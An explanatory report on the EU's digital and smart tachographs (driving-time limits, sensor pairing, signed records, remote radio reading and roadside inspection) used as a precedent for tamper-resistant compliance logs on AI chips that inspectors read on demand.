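# EU digital tachographs as a precedent for compliance logs kept on AI chips and inspected on demand

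## Recording, reporting and blocking: three ways to check compliance

Most heavy trucks and coaches in the European Union carry a tachograph, a sealed device that records when the driver drives, does other work, is on call or rests, along with the vehicle's speed and the distance it covers. It stores this log in the vehicle and on the driver's smart card. Inspectors read the log to check whether the driver has kept to EU limits on driving time. Those limits are meant to prevent driver fatigue and contribute to good working conditions, road safety and fair competition, according to the European Commission's report on the *issuance by Member States of temporary driver cards* (2024). The device does not regularly send data to the state. The tachograph is therefore a working example of hardware that keeps a tamper-resistant log for an inspector to read on request, an arrangement that might also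 suit AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models.

National authorities checked about 3.6 million vehicles at the roadside in 2021 and 2022, according to the European Commission's report on the *implementation in 2021-2022 of Regulation (EC) No 561/2006* (2024). At a roadside check, the officer inserts a control card, which member states issue to their inspection bodies, and can then read, print or copy the contents of the tachograph's memory and the driver's card. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014), which governs tachographs, the driver must also hand over any manual records and printouts from that day and the 56 days before it. The officer may find that the driver drove for eleven hours in another country on a Tuesday three weeks earlier and skipped a break the next day, even though nobody had reported either fact to any authority. The driver's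 employer must also keep the records for at least a year, but only has to produce them when an officer asks.

### The driving-time rules

The limits come from the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 561/2006* (2006), which covers goods vehicles above 3.5 tonnes and vehicles built to carry more than nine people, driver included. Lawmakers have amended it since. The European Union's *EU rules for working in road transport*, an official guide for drivers, gives the current figures:

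| | Standard rule | Permitted variation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driving in a day | 9 hours | 10 hours, at most twice a week |
| Driving in a week | 56 hours | |
| Driving in two consecutive weeks | 90 hours | |
| Break | 45 minutes after 4½ hours of driving | 15 minutes, then 30 minutes |
| Daily rest | 11 hours in every 24 | 3 hours, then 9 hours; or 9 hours alone, at most three times between two weekly rests |
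| Weekly rest | 45 hours after six days | At least 24 hours, every second week, if the driver makes up the difference before the end of the third following week |

The weekly maximum is four nine-hour days plus two ten-hour days. The fortnightly cap leaves a driver who uses all of it only 34 hours for the following week. A driver may exceed these limits by an hour to reach home or the company's base for a weekly rest, or by two hours if the rest is a full 45-hour one. On international goods routes, a driver may also take two shortened weekly rests in a row abroad, under conditions assessed over four consecutive weeks.

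An officer who could see only the present day could enforce little beyond the break and the daily driving limit. According to the 2006 regulation's preamble, experience had shown that the fortnightly driving cap was unenforceable unless roadside checks covered the whole two weeks. The preamble also called for inspectors to see the preceding 28 days. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2020/1054* (2020) doubled the period to 56 days, and the Norwegian Public Roads Administration's *New requirements applying to tachographs* dates the change in practice to 31 December 2024. A driver has about 28 days to make up one shortened weekly rest, so a 28-day record would often have shown the shortened rest before the deadline for making it up. A longer record lets an officer check whether the driver ever made up the missing rest.

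### From paper disc to smart tachograph

The analogue tachograph, the oldest type still in use, records on a paper disc. A 1985 regulation governed it until the 2014 regulation took over. A 1998 regulation provided for the digital type, which has electronic memory and driver cards, but in 2006 lawmakers still described its effects as yet to come. The smart tachograph, which adds satellite positioning and a short-range radio link, became compulsory in newly registered vehicles on 15 June 2019, and a second version followed on 21 August 2023, according to the European Commission's *Social rules in road transport* (2023). The second version also logs border crossings automatically and records the vehicle's position when it loads or unloads. Since 1 July 2026, vans above 2.5 tonnes have needed the second version if they carry goods for hire across borders or do domestic haulage in a foreign member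 state, according to the European Labour Authority's *Driving and rest rules and compulsory tachographs apply to light commercial vehicles*. New types have replaced old ones slowly. Of the vehicles that inspectors stopped in 2019 and 2020, 20% still had an analogue tachograph (59% in Romania), 74% had a digital one and 3% had a smart one.

### Blocking, recording and reporting

A tachograph is one way to make a machine help enforce a rule on its own use. Under *local enforcement*, the device itself blocks the forbidden act, whether or not it also keeps a record. Under *inspection on demand*, the device allows the act but stores a record locally, which it releases only when an authorised inspector asks for it. Under *routine reporting*, the device automatically sends data on its use to an authority at regular intervals.

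A speed limiter is a form of local enforcement. It restricts the engine to keep a truck below a set speed, however hard the driver presses the pedal. No inspector has to be present when the driver tries to speed, and the limiter doesn't have to store any data.

A tachograph does not block violations. The 2014 regulation lists fifteen functions that a digital tachograph must perform, including measuring speed, reading cards, detecting faults and printing, but none of them controls the engine. The most the device does to intervene is warn the driver before the maximum continuous driving time runs out and again when it does. Each warning includes a visual signal that lasts at least 30 seconds unless the driver presses a key to end it. The driver can then keep driving, and the tachograph records the breach. Only people can stop the truck, and the 2006 regulation's preamble includes immobilising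 the vehicle among the measures that should be open to member states when they detect serious infringements. Without inspections, drivers could exceed the limits daily and the tachographs' accurate records would have no effect.

A box in the cab that uploaded every journey to a ministry's server each night would be an example of routine reporting. Like a tachograph, it would not stop the truck. But it would give the authority data on every driver, including the many who had done nothing wrong, rather than only on the drivers it had chosen to check. The authority's software could then search all of that data for breaches without an officer leaving the office.

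The smart tachograph can transmit data by radio from a moving truck, but this is still inspection on demand rather than routine reporting. The European Union's tachograph regulation permits the exchange only when the inspectors' equipment requests it, and limits the data to a short list of warning signs and basic settings that help inspectors decide which trucks to stop. Authorities must delete the data within three hours unless the data suggest possible manipulation or misuse, and may not issue automatic fines based on them. Inspection on demand differs from routine reporting in who starts the exchange and how much the authority keeps afterwards, whether the data travel by radio or by cable.

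Tachographs record a tired driver's hours rather than block the driver, probably in part because blocking suits rules that a device can apply without judgement, such as a maximum speed. The driving-time rules have many exceptions that depend on facts outside the truck. A driver may interrupt a daily rest twice, for an hour in total, to board a ferry or train, provided that he or she has a bunk or sleeper cabin there. The extra hour or two of driving allowed at the end of a week depends on whether the driver is really heading home or to base. A recorder can log the hours and leave an officer to hear the explanation, whereas a device that cut the engine would have to act immediately, possibly on a motorway.

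The three designs also differ in how people find out that a device has failed or been disabled. With reporting, a missing upload gives warning the next morning. A disabled tachograph may go unnoticed until an officer next checks the truck, which could be months later. A disabled speed limiter gives no sign to anyone outside the cab unless another device records the speed. Tachographs do this on heavy trucks, and the 2014 regulation says their data may help verify compliance with laws including the EU directive on speed limiters. A recording device can therefore serve as a check on a blocking device.

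The delay matters for inspection on demand, though, because the record sits for weeks with the people it could incriminate. Lawmakers clearly expected some of them to interfere with it. The regulation defines an "event" as an abnormal operation that may result from a fraud attempt, and requires the tachograph to detect and record such events. It also forbids drivers and companies from falsifying or destroying data, and requires member states to ban the making, advertising and selling of manipulation devices.

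### Why governments want to know how AI chips are used

Data centres install AI chips by the thousand, and a leading developer may use more than 100,000 to train its systems. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which grew out of a workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy, explains why governments might focus on these chips. The risks it covers are cyberattacks and biological weapons that AI makes easier, military uses that raise the risk of war, and AI systems that escape human control. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and send across the world, but chips are physical objects, and a few companies control their supply. TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, Nvidia designs them, and ASML makes essential manufacturing equipment. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than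 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule could target them while affecting almost no one else.

Chip use is also a rough guide to what a developer is building. The computing used in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year over a decade, and models have become more capable as it grew. An authority that knew how many chips had run together, and for how long, could roughly tell who was training the most powerful systems, though it would know little about what those systems could do.

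Governments have already written rules that depend on such facts. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report any system they trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The order relied on developers to supply their own figures, rather like a driver who fills in a logbook by hand. The United States also restricts exports of advanced chips, but O'Gara and colleagues cite evidence that large numbers have reached restricted countries anyway. A lack of reliable evidence is a bigger problem between rivals, because a company or country that suspects its competitors of breaking a shared rule has a reason to break it first. Reliable evidence of compliance would weaken that reason.

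Owners have grounds to resist the obvious remedy, which is for the chips to report continuously. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a careless design could give governments a new means of surveillance, which they might use to suppress legitimate activity, and that companies may fear for their trade secrets. Even a feed showing only how many chips were busy, and when, could reveal that a company had begun a large training run, roughly how large it was and when it ended, long before the company announced a product. A competitor would pay for that information, and a foreign intelligence service might try to steal it. The owner would also have to trust the authority to protect the data for as long as it kept them. Truck drivers face a milder version of this problem. The tachograph regulation addresses it by restricting what the device may permanently store and what authorities may do with the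 data. For instance, the device may store the vehicle's position at certain points of the working day, but never the whole route.

O'Gara and colleagues group their proposals into those that give outsiders more visibility and those that enforce a rule. A chip that refuses to run without a valid licence would enforce a rule locally, as a speed limiter does. A chip can provide visibility by routinely sending out its data, or by keeping a compliance log that inspectors can ask to see. Such a log is a tamper-resistant record of the facts that show whether the chip's owner has followed a rule. It would expose much less of the owner's business than routine reporting, but the evidence would stay in the owner's building until an inspector asked for it.

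Nobody appears to have published a comparison between compliance logs on AI chips and the tachograph, so any conclusion about chips is an inference from evidence about trucks. The practical questions are how much people falsify records when they control a recorder that could incriminate them and the state checks it only occasionally, how much of that falsification inspectors find, and whether a data centre would do better or worse than a truck.

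## How a tachograph turns driving into a signed record

Anyone who wants to falsify a tachograph record has to interfere somewhere between the truck's gearbox and the file that an inspector reads. A motion sensor, usually on the gearbox, sends a signal when the truck moves. A cable carries the signal to the vehicle unit in the cab, which has a processor, a clock, a memory, a display, a printer and two card slots. The vehicle unit turns the signal into a log of the driver's activities and stores it in its own memory and on the driver's card. When someone copies the log out, the copy carries a digital signature. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* specifies how each step must work in a smart tachograph. As amended to 2020, it describes the first version of the device, and the second version has the same basic design but records more.

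### From gearbox to logbook

The motion sensor produces electrical pulses as the gearbox's output shaft turns. The vehicle unit counts the pulses and divides by the number per kilometre to get the distance. That number varies from truck to truck, so a tachograph workshop approved by a national authority measures it and enters it when calibrating the device. A truck that produces 8,000 pulses per kilometre sends about 178 a second at 80 km/h. For vehicles that produce between 4,000 and 25,000 pulses per kilometre, the specification allows the recorded distance to be wrong by up to 4% in use.

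The truck counts as moving once the unit has received more than one pulse a second for at least five seconds. At 8,000 pulses per kilometre, that is 0.45 km/h, so creeping forward in a queue counts as driving. This test doesn't depend on the pulses-per-kilometre figure the workshop entered. If the workshop typed in 10,000 instead of 8,000, the tachograph would record 80 km/h as 64 km/h and every journey as a fifth shorter than it was, but the recorded hours of driving would stay the same. To hide driving time, someone has to interfere with the pulses or the vehicle unit, or keep the driving off the driver's card.

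While the truck moves, the unit automatically logs "driving" for the driver and "availability" (time on call) for any co-driver. When the truck stops, the unit logs "other work" for the driver until the driver selects something else. If the driver selects "break" within two minutes, the break counts from the moment the truck stopped. If the driver forgets for ten minutes, the record shows ten minutes of "other work", and a 45-minute stop includes only 35 minutes of break, which is too short.

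The tachograph logs activity by the minute. It assigns each minute the activity that filled the longest unbroken stretch of that minute, except that a minute between two minutes of driving always counts as driving. A stop at a traffic light therefore doesn't appear in the activity log, and a driver who spends twenty seconds moving a truck across a yard may not log any driving.

The tachograph measures only driving. The driver declares other work, availability and rest, including for time spent away from the truck. When a driver inserts the card, the unit lets him or her enter activities for the period since it was last taken out. It accepts other work, availability or rest, but not driving, and it rejects entries that overlap. The specification treats any time left blank as "unknown". The driver can't change entries after confirming them. The EU's 2014 regulation forbids member states to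 demand forms attesting to what drivers did while away from the vehicle, so an inspector may have little other evidence about those hours.

All times in the record are in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), even if the display shows local time. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/502* (2018), which amended the specification, requires the unit to reset its clock from the satellite signal every 12 hours. If the clock and the signal differ by more than a minute, the unit corrects the clock and records both times as a "time conflict". The amendment separates these automatic corrections from a workshop's routine adjustments because a sudden discrepancy may follow attempted tampering.

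### Pairing the sensor with the vehicle unit

The cable between the sensor and the vehicle unit is an obvious place to cheat, since a cheap circuit can produce electrical pulses. The specification therefore requires the system to protect the integrity and authenticity of the data, so that the unit can detect if someone has changed the data or substituted a different source. The unit can do this because a workshop first pairs it with one sensor, which gives the two devices a shared secret key.

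Each sensor leaves the factory with its own pairing key and an encrypted copy of that key. Decrypting the copy requires a master key, which is split between the vehicle unit and the workshop's smart card. When the workshop inserts its card, the unit combines the two parts, reads the encrypted copy from the sensor and decrypts it. The unit then generates a new session key and sends it to the sensor, encrypted with the pairing key so that only that sensor can read it. From then on, the two devices use the session key to protect their messages. A standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) specifies the sequence of instructions for pairing.

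The ISO standard provides for a real-time speed signal, made up of plain pulses, and a separate data signal. Over the data line, the vehicle unit can obtain the sensor's own pulse count in encrypted form and compare it with the pulses it received. If someone cut the cable and fed in slower pulses, the counts would not match. The unit records a "motion data error" if the data flow stops or a message fails the integrity or authenticity check. The unit also stores the date and the sensor's serial number for its 20 most recent pairings, and the sensor stores its first and latest pairings, so an unexplained change of sensor leaves evidence.

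Pairing protects the signal only after it leaves the sensor. If the sensor fails to pick up the shaft's rotation, it will send authentic messages that show a moving truck as stationary. Smart tachographs therefore also compare the sensor's data with movement calculated from satellite positions.

### What the tachograph stores, and for how long

The vehicle unit's memory works as a loop: when it fills up, new data replace the oldest. The European Commission's specification sets these minimum periods and quantities:

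| Data in the vehicle unit | How much it keeps |
| --- | --- |
| Each change of activity, with the time and whether a card was in the slot | 365 days |
| Each card insertion and withdrawal, with the holder's name, card number and odometer reading | 365 days |
| Position at the start and end of the working day and after every three hours of driving | 365 days |
| Odometer reading at midnight | 365 days |
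| Speed, once a second | The last 24 hours of movement |
| Calibrations | The 20 most recent, plus the first ones |
| Inspections with a control card | The 20 most recent |
| Power cuts, motion data errors and driving without a card | The longest on each of the last 10 days when one occurred, plus the 5 longest in 365 days |
| Attempts to breach security | The 10 most recent of each type |

The 365 days are an estimate that assumes heavy use, with six card insertions and 256 changes of activity a day. A truck with one driver would normally take longer to fill the memory. A truck driven nine hours a day overwrites its detailed speed record in less than three working days, but the unit also keeps a summary of the worst cases of speeding that lasted more than a minute.

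The second version of the smart tachograph records border crossings, loading and unloading, and whether the vehicle was carrying goods or passengers. If there is no satellite signal where the device should record a position, it records the nearest place that has one. Trucks that had a first-version smart tachograph and operated outside their country of registration needed the second version by 19 August 2025, according to atd.lv's *Mobility package*, a Latvian guide to the changes.

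The driver card holds a copy of the driver's recent record across all the trucks he or she has driven. For example, it has room for at least 252 of the positions that the tachograph records after every three hours of driving, enough for 84 working days at three positions a day.

The unit also records faults, which suggest a broken component, and events, which are possible signs of fraud. The specification lists fifteen types of event. Some are ordinary misuse, such as inserting a card while driving. Others suggest interference with the hardware, such as a power cut of more than 200 milliseconds to the sensor or the vehicle unit, unless starting the engine caused it. The memory must keep its data for up to a year without external power, so cutting the power does not erase it.

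The unit keeps the longest events as well as recent ones, which makes evidence harder to remove. A driver who disconnected the power for an hour could not remove that event from the yearly list by causing dozens of brief cuts afterwards. That would take five cuts of more than an hour each, which would also be suspicious.

Several of the most important alarms, including those for power cuts, motion data errors and security breaches, are off while a workshop card has the unit in calibration mode. Workshops have to disconnect and replace parts, and the unit would otherwise log these repairs as attempted fraud. The record therefore depends on workshops being honest while they have the parts open.

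### What a digital signature proves

Each vehicle unit and each card has a private key and a matching public key. Each keeps its private key in protected hardware and uses it to compute a signature from the data in a download. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the data, but cannot use that key to make a new signature. If a company downloads a driver's record and changes one minute of driving to rest, the signature no longer matches the file.

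An inspector also needs to know that the public key belongs to an approved tachograph and not to a laptop with forged data. A chain of certificates, which are signed statements about who holds a key, provides this assurance. The Commission's Joint Research Centre operates the European root authority, which certifies the keys of the national authorities. They in turn certify the keys of cards and vehicle units. The inspector's software uses the root authority's public key to check the national authority's certificate, the national authority's key to check the device's certificate, and the device's key to check the data. A Polish inspector can therefore verify a Portuguese driver's record without contacting anyone in Portugal. Cards and vehicle units also use their certificates to authenticate each other when a driver inserts a card.

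A valid signature proves that a particular device produced the data and that nobody has altered them since it signed them, provided its private key has remained secret. The vehicle unit signs the data at download, which may be months after the journey. Until then, the record's integrity depends on the protection of the unit's memory.

The signature can't prove that the data were true. The unit will sign "rest" for an hour of driving if the sensor reported no movement. A card will sign a rest period that the driver typed in by hand, even if the driver spent it unloading pallets. A record in a driver's name also doesn't prove that the driver was at the wheel, because the tachograph identifies the card rather than the person.

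Satellite positions have the same weakness, since a receiver can process a false signal. Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, now offers message authentication, which lets a receiver check that navigation data came from Galileo. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/980* (2023) covers its use in a transitional version of the smart tachograph. Like pairing for the motion sensor, authentication extends protection to the data the tachograph receives.

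### Four cards and their access rights

The vehicle unit gives each user different rights depending on the type of card in its slot:

| Card | Holder | What it allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driver card | One named driver | Recording the driver's activities and viewing data, with other people's names hidden |
| Company card | A transport company | Viewing, printing and downloading driver data for periods that no other company has locked |
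| Workshop card | Staff of an approved workshop, fitter or manufacturer | Activating, testing and calibrating the tachograph, and downloading data |
| Control card | An inspection body, sometimes a named officer | Reading, printing and downloading all the data, and checking the calibration |

No card authorises its holder to edit records of past driving. A workshop can change the clock and the calibration settings, but the tachograph records the workshop's name, its card number, and the old and new values.

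A company locks the data when it starts using a truck, so that later users can't read its drivers' records. If another company locks in before the first has locked out, the first lock ends automatically. These locks restrict only company cards, not control cards. A person with no card can see driver data for the current day and the previous eight days, but not the drivers' names.

Driver cards work like identity documents. Each driver may hold only one valid card, and national authorities search each other's registers before issuing one. A card lasts up to five years. An authority may withdraw it if it was forged, obtained through a false application or used by someone else, but not to punish the holder for driving too long. A driver who loses the card may keep driving for up to 15 days, or longer if the truck needs more time to return to base. During that time, the driver must print the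 record at the start and end of each journey and sign it by hand. A workshop card, which gives access to the most sensitive functions, lasts at most a year, and the authority must check that the workshop still meets the conditions before renewing it.

### Approval, seals and calibration

Signatures and access rights depend on reliable hardware, so the 2014 regulation controls which devices may be sold. A manufacturer must obtain type approval from a member state for each model of vehicle unit, motion sensor and card. The application needs three certificates. A recognised security body certifies that the product meets its security requirements, the national approval authority certifies that it functions properly, and a laboratory under the Commission's responsibility certifies that it works with the other approved equipment. Evaluators assess security under the Common Criteria, an international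 system for assessing products against published requirements.

After approval, manufacturers must keep testing their products for vulnerabilities at least every two years. The security body also runs tests to confirm that people with publicly available knowledge can't exploit known weaknesses. This is a modest standard, because a device could meet it and still be vulnerable to a specialist who has found an unpublished flaw or to someone inside the manufacturer. If the tests reveal a weakness in equipment already on the market, the authority that approved it must ensure that the problem is addressed, and may withdraw the approval.

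Tachograph manufacturers must notify the approval authority of any change in software or hardware before they apply it, and a change that calls for a new security certificate also needs a new type approval. These rules make it harder to slip a hidden function into an approved device. They probably also slow security fixes, although the specification allows minor revisions without new tests.

Physical seals protect the tachograph connections that signatures can't. The workshop seals any connection vulnerable to tampering, including the joint between the sensor and the gearbox, and puts its own special mark on each seal. During calibration, the unit stores the seals' identifiers. An inspector can compare these with the seals on the truck to check whether someone has replaced one without recording it.

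Mechanics sometimes have to break a seal to repair the truck itself. When they do, the truck must carry a written statement of the date, time and reason. Within seven days, a workshop must check and calibrate the tachograph and then fit a new seal. Inspectors may also break seals during a check. They must keep their control card in the tachograph until they finish, so that the device itself records the inspection.

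A workshop must inspect every tachograph at least once every two years. It checks the seals, looks for manipulation devices or traces of them, and measures the tyres, because a tyre with a smaller circumference turns more often per kilometre and makes the tachograph overstate the distance. A vehicle unit may operate for 15 years, which allows for about seven inspections. Authorities must audit each workshop's procedures every two years and make unannounced technical visits to at least 10% of workshops annually. At that minimum rate, a workshop could expect an unannounced visit about once a decade, and the two-year audits need not involve a visit.

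### One day, recorded twice

Suppose that a driver does ten minutes of checks, drives for 4½ hours, takes a 45-minute break and then drives for another five hours, at an average of 72 km/h. The European Commission's specification builds a printout from blocks of data and leaves spaces where information is unknown or the reader has no right to see it. In a simplified form, an inspector would find these entries:

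| Time (UTC) | Entry | Odometer (km) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 05:50 | Card inserted; other work; position | 412,300 |
| 06:00 | Driving | |
| 08:00 | Position after three hours of driving | 412,444 |
| 10:30 | Break | |
| 11:15 | Driving | |
| 11:45 | Position after three hours of driving | 412,660 |
| 14:45 | Position after three hours of driving | 412,876 |
| 16:15 | Other work | |
| 16:30 | Card withdrawn; position | 412,984 |

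The 08:00 entry comes after the driver has driven for only two hours because the three-hour counter is tied to the truck, not the driver. The counter has been running since a workshop activated the tachograph, and nobody can reset it. In this example, it had already counted an hour since its last entry when the driver set off.

Driving 9½ hours in total is legal if the driver has done so at most once already that week. The five hours of driving after the break are illegal because they exceed the 4½-hour limit. The tachograph would have warned the driver shortly before 15:45 and again at 15:45, and the inspector can see that the truck continued for another half hour.

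Now suppose that the driver tries to hide this. He makes exactly the same journey, but stops for a moment at 13:00 and takes out his card, which the slot releases only when the truck is stationary. He drives for an hour without it, stops again at 14:00, puts it back and enters a break for the missing hour. The card and the vehicle unit now contain different versions of the afternoon:

| Time (UTC) | Driver card | Vehicle unit |
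| --- | --- | --- |
| 11:15 | Driving | Driving, card inserted |
| 13:00 | Break, entered by hand | Card withdrawn at 412,750 km; driving without a card |
| 14:00 | Driving | Card inserted at 412,822 km; note of a manual entry; driving |
| 16:15 | Other work | Other work, card inserted |
| Driving in the whole day | 8 h 30 min | 9 h 30 min |

The driver's card shows a long break and compliance with every limit, but the vehicle unit shows that the truck travelled 72 km during that break. Both records would pass a signature check because nobody has altered them. They conflict because the card's record comes from what the driver typed, while the unit's comes from the sensor's measurements.

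The driver could instead leave the hour blank. The card would then show an unknown period, which would prompt questions. But under the European Commission's specification, the tachograph counts an unknown period of at least 45 minutes as a break when it calculates continuous driving time, so the warning at 15:45 would not appear. The specification also states that this calculation doesn't determine how the law should treat the time.

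An inspector with access to the vehicle unit could find the missing hour in several ways. The unit would list an event for driving without an appropriate card from 13:00 to 14:00. The driver could prevent that event by setting the tachograph to "out of scope", a condition for journeys to which the rules don't apply, but the activity log would still show an hour of driving with no card, and the odometer readings would still have a gap. The driver would also have to explain withdrawing the card, because the 2014 regulation generally requires drivers to leave it in until the end of the working day.

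The card alone would provide a subtler clue. It holds positions from 11:45 and 14:45, the second triggered when the truck's counter reached three hours of driving since the first. The card shows only two hours of driving between those times, but the odometer readings stored with the positions are 216 km apart. To cover that distance in two hours, the truck would have had to average 108 km/h, which is too fast for a truck with a working speed limiter. An inspector or suitable software would have to compare these records to notice the discrepancy. There could also be an innocent explanation, such as a colleague driving for an hour with his or her own card, and only the vehicle unit's record could rule that out. If the driver has changed trucks by the next roadside check, the inspector won't have that vehicle unit there to examine.

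## How inspectors read the record and what limits its use

The driver who hid an hour of driving by taking out his card left evidence in the truck's vehicle unit, but whether inspectors find it depends on how they read the record. They can query a few warning fields by radio while the truck is moving, stop the truck and read the vehicle unit and the driver's card, or visit the company and ask for the data it has kept.

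| | Remote reading | Roadside check | Company check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where | A moving truck | A stopped truck | The company's premises |
| What the inspector sees | 19 or 25 fields | The driver's card, the vehicle unit, and any printouts and manual records from that day and the 56 days before | At least a year of records on the company's drivers and trucks |
| Identifies the driver | No | Yes | Yes |
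| What can follow directly | A decision to stop the truck | A penalty, or a test at a workshop | A penalty |

### Reading a passing truck by radio

Under the European Commission's technical specification for smart tachographs, an officer can read a truck's tachograph remotely, either from the roadside with a hand-held or tripod-mounted radio reader or from a patrol car. The officer aims the reader at the centre of the truck's windscreen, near the tachograph's antenna. Before the reader requests the data, the officer must insert a smart card, which enables the exchange and lets the reader decrypt the reply.

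The European Commission's amended specification positions the antenna for a reader 15 metres in front of the truck and 2 metres above the ground. A truck travelling at 80 km/h covers 15 metres in about 0.7 seconds, so the vehicle unit prepares its answer in advance. Every 60 seconds it updates the data fields, encrypts them and copies them to a memory connected to the antenna, replacing the previous set. Anyone who intercepted the reply without an inspector's equipment would get only encrypted data.

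The first version of the smart tachograph sends these 19 fields:

| Subject | Fields |
| --- | --- |
| Identification | Registration number; time of the latest update |
| Driver cards | Whether a valid driver card is in the slot; whether a second driver's card is in the slot; driving without a valid card; card inserted while driving; last session not closed properly |
| Movement | Current speed; whether the current activity is driving; speeding; motion data error; conflict between sources of motion data; fault in the motion sensor or satellite receiver |
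| Power, clock and security | Longest power cut; latest clock adjustment; latest attempt to breach security |
| Workshop visits | Latest calibration; previous calibration; first installation |

For speeding, driving without a card and several other irregularities, the field gives only a yes or no for the last ten days. It doesn't include the time, place or duration.

The second version sends 25 fields, according to the trade-press article *EU-wide remote tachograph implementation delayed in some countries* (trans.iNFO, 2024). Of the six additions, one gives the time of the last satellite position that the tachograph could authenticate, and five give driving times since the last break and by day, week and fortnight. The first version's fields mostly help an officer spot a truck with a suspicious tachograph, while the new ones can also point to a driver who has been driving for too long.

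If an officer had queried the truck at 13:30, during the hidden hour, the reply would have shown that it was being driven with no valid card in the slot. A query a week later would have shown that someone had driven it without a valid card in the last ten days. By then, a different driver might have been at the wheel, and the reply would not have identified the first one, because the specification forbids sending the driver's identity. Remote reading also can't detect a driver who is using someone else's card, because the reply shows only that a valid card is in the slot, not whose it is.

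Most of the fields depend on the tachograph having detected a problem. If it receives a false signal that looks like real movement and causes no error, the truck will seem normal. The current speed is more useful because an officer can measure it independently. If a radar gun shows 80 km/h on an open stretch of motorway and the tachograph reports zero, somebody has probably tampered with the tachograph. The data may be a minute old, so a small difference might only mean the truck has changed speed.

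The specification describes remote reading as a "pre-filter" that does not replace a formal inspection. This makes sense because many of the recorded events can have innocent explanations. A mechanic may have disconnected the power, a sensor may have broken, or a workshop may have had a good reason to calibrate the tachograph twice in a month. The driver, who probably doesn't know about the reading, has had no chance to explain. The officer therefore uses the data to decide whether to stop the truck, by criteria that the specification leaves to the authorities.

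The EU's tachograph regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014*, turns this principle into legal limits. Besides banning automatic fines and limiting how long data can be kept to three hours, it requires the authority to delete the data if an officer stops the truck and finds no manipulation or misuse. The authority may share the data only with other authorities that control driving and rest periods, and with judicial bodies in ongoing proceedings. Companies must tell their drivers that remote reading is possible. Drivers and companies must take deletion partly on trust, though, because the copy is in the authority's equipment, where they cannot check it.

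A driver could try to avoid a reading by covering or disconnecting the antenna. The specification treats both as violations, but an officer who gets no reply can't be sure the driver did either, because older tachographs have no radio link. An older tachograph is becoming a less plausible explanation for foreign trucks, since vehicles operating outside their country of registration had until the end of 2024 to replace analogue or older digital tachographs with smart ones. Trucks used only in their home country may still have an older device.

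### A slow start for the radio readers

Remote reading also requires inspectors to have the equipment, and many countries took years to buy it. The tachograph regulation as adopted in 2014 gave them 15 years from the date smart tachographs became compulsory in new vehicles, so the deadline would have been 2034. The radio technology was ready much earlier. According to *Proof of Concept (PoC) of the remote interrogation for the smart tachograph* (2017), a report from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, the manufacturer Q-Free built a prototype that passed its tests, and the centre showed it to visitors in May 2016. In 2020, lawmakers brought the deadline forward to August 2024.

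When the deadline arrived, trans.iNFO reported that Dutch inspectors had used remote reading since August 2021 and Polish inspectors since November 2021. Germany and Denmark followed in 2022, Belgium, France and Italy in 2023, and Austria in February 2024. But the Catalan police had only just received eight readers, and Finland had about one for each control station. Hungary's police had none, and Lithuania's inspectorate expected its first at the beginning of 2025. The regulation requires member states to equip their authorities only "to an appropriate extent", so a country with a few readers could argue that it had complied.

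Bulgaria began about 18 months late. Darik News (2026) reported that its road transport agency had seven antennas and had used them on 27 February and 11 March 2026 in the regions of Blagoevgrad, Plovdiv and Haskovo. Inspectors checked 108 trucks and buses and found 27 infringements. Fifteen concerned tachographs, working time and rest, including driving without a card, using another person's card, failing to enter time spent away from the vehicle and missing a tachograph's periodic inspection. The other 12 included technical defects and missing licences. Inspectors took one vehicle off the road until its owner repaired it.

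The figures don't establish the agency's claim that the antennas made its checks much more effective by directing them at vehicles with a real risk of an infringement. The operation was small and had no comparison group, such as trucks stopped at random on the same roads and days. The report also doesn't give the number of vehicles that the antennas queried or the number that triggered a warning. Inspectors found an average of one infringement for every four vehicles, but they might have found as many without the antennas. The radio fields could not have revealed some of the infringements, such as the use of another person's card or the missing entries, so inspectors must have found those in the full check.

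### At the roadside

An officer who stops a truck and inserts a control card can see the driver's name and the full record, not just the limited data available remotely. Under the 2014 regulation, member states must provide the control cards, the download tools and some means of analysing the files. Drivers must be able to produce the paper discs from any truck with an analogue tachograph that they drove in the previous 56 days. Otherwise a driver could hide a long day by spending it in one of those trucks.

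Analysing the data takes training. According to the European Commission, about 54,700 officers took part in checks across the EU, excluding Italy, in 2019 and 2020. Only about 20,100 of them had training in analysing digital tachographs, and they shared about 13,100 sets of equipment. In Germany, about 2,800 of 15,600 officers had the training, while in France all 5,500 did. The untrained officers may have had other tasks, such as examining brakes or loads, so the figures don't show how many tachograph checks went wrong. Still, many of the officers who might stop a truck can probably make only limited use of a detailed record.

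A separate EU law, Directive 2006/22/EC, lists the main points inspectors must check at the roadside and at companies, and the standard equipment they need. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) states that the Commission did not amend either list between August 2020 and July 2025, because no member state had asked for a change and the Commission saw no need for one. During that period, new tachographs began to record border crossings, loading and unloading.

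An officer can find an hour of driving missing from the driver's card by comparing the card with the vehicle unit, provided the driver is still in the same truck. If he has changed trucks, the officer has only the card and any papers in the cab. A fuel receipt from 13:20, for example, might come from a town the driver could not have reached if he had stopped at 13:00, as his card records.

When a tachograph breaks, the regulation requires the driver to write down the missing periods by hand and sign them, and the company to have the device repaired as soon as circumstances permit. If the truck can't return to base within a week, the repair must happen on the way. Authorities must be able to ban the truck from use if the device isn't repaired in time. An officer who finds a handwritten record therefore has to judge whether the tachograph failed or someone disabled it, and how long ago.

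If the check gives reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, the officer can send the truck to an authorised workshop. The workshop tests whether the tachograph works, stores data correctly and is calibrated correctly. It can also search for manipulation devices. If it finds one, the authorities may remove the device, parts of the tachograph and the driver's card and use them as evidence under national rules. An officer who breaks a seal to look inside must issue a statement that includes the time, the seal's number and the number of the control card. The company can use this statement to account for the broken seal at a later inspection.

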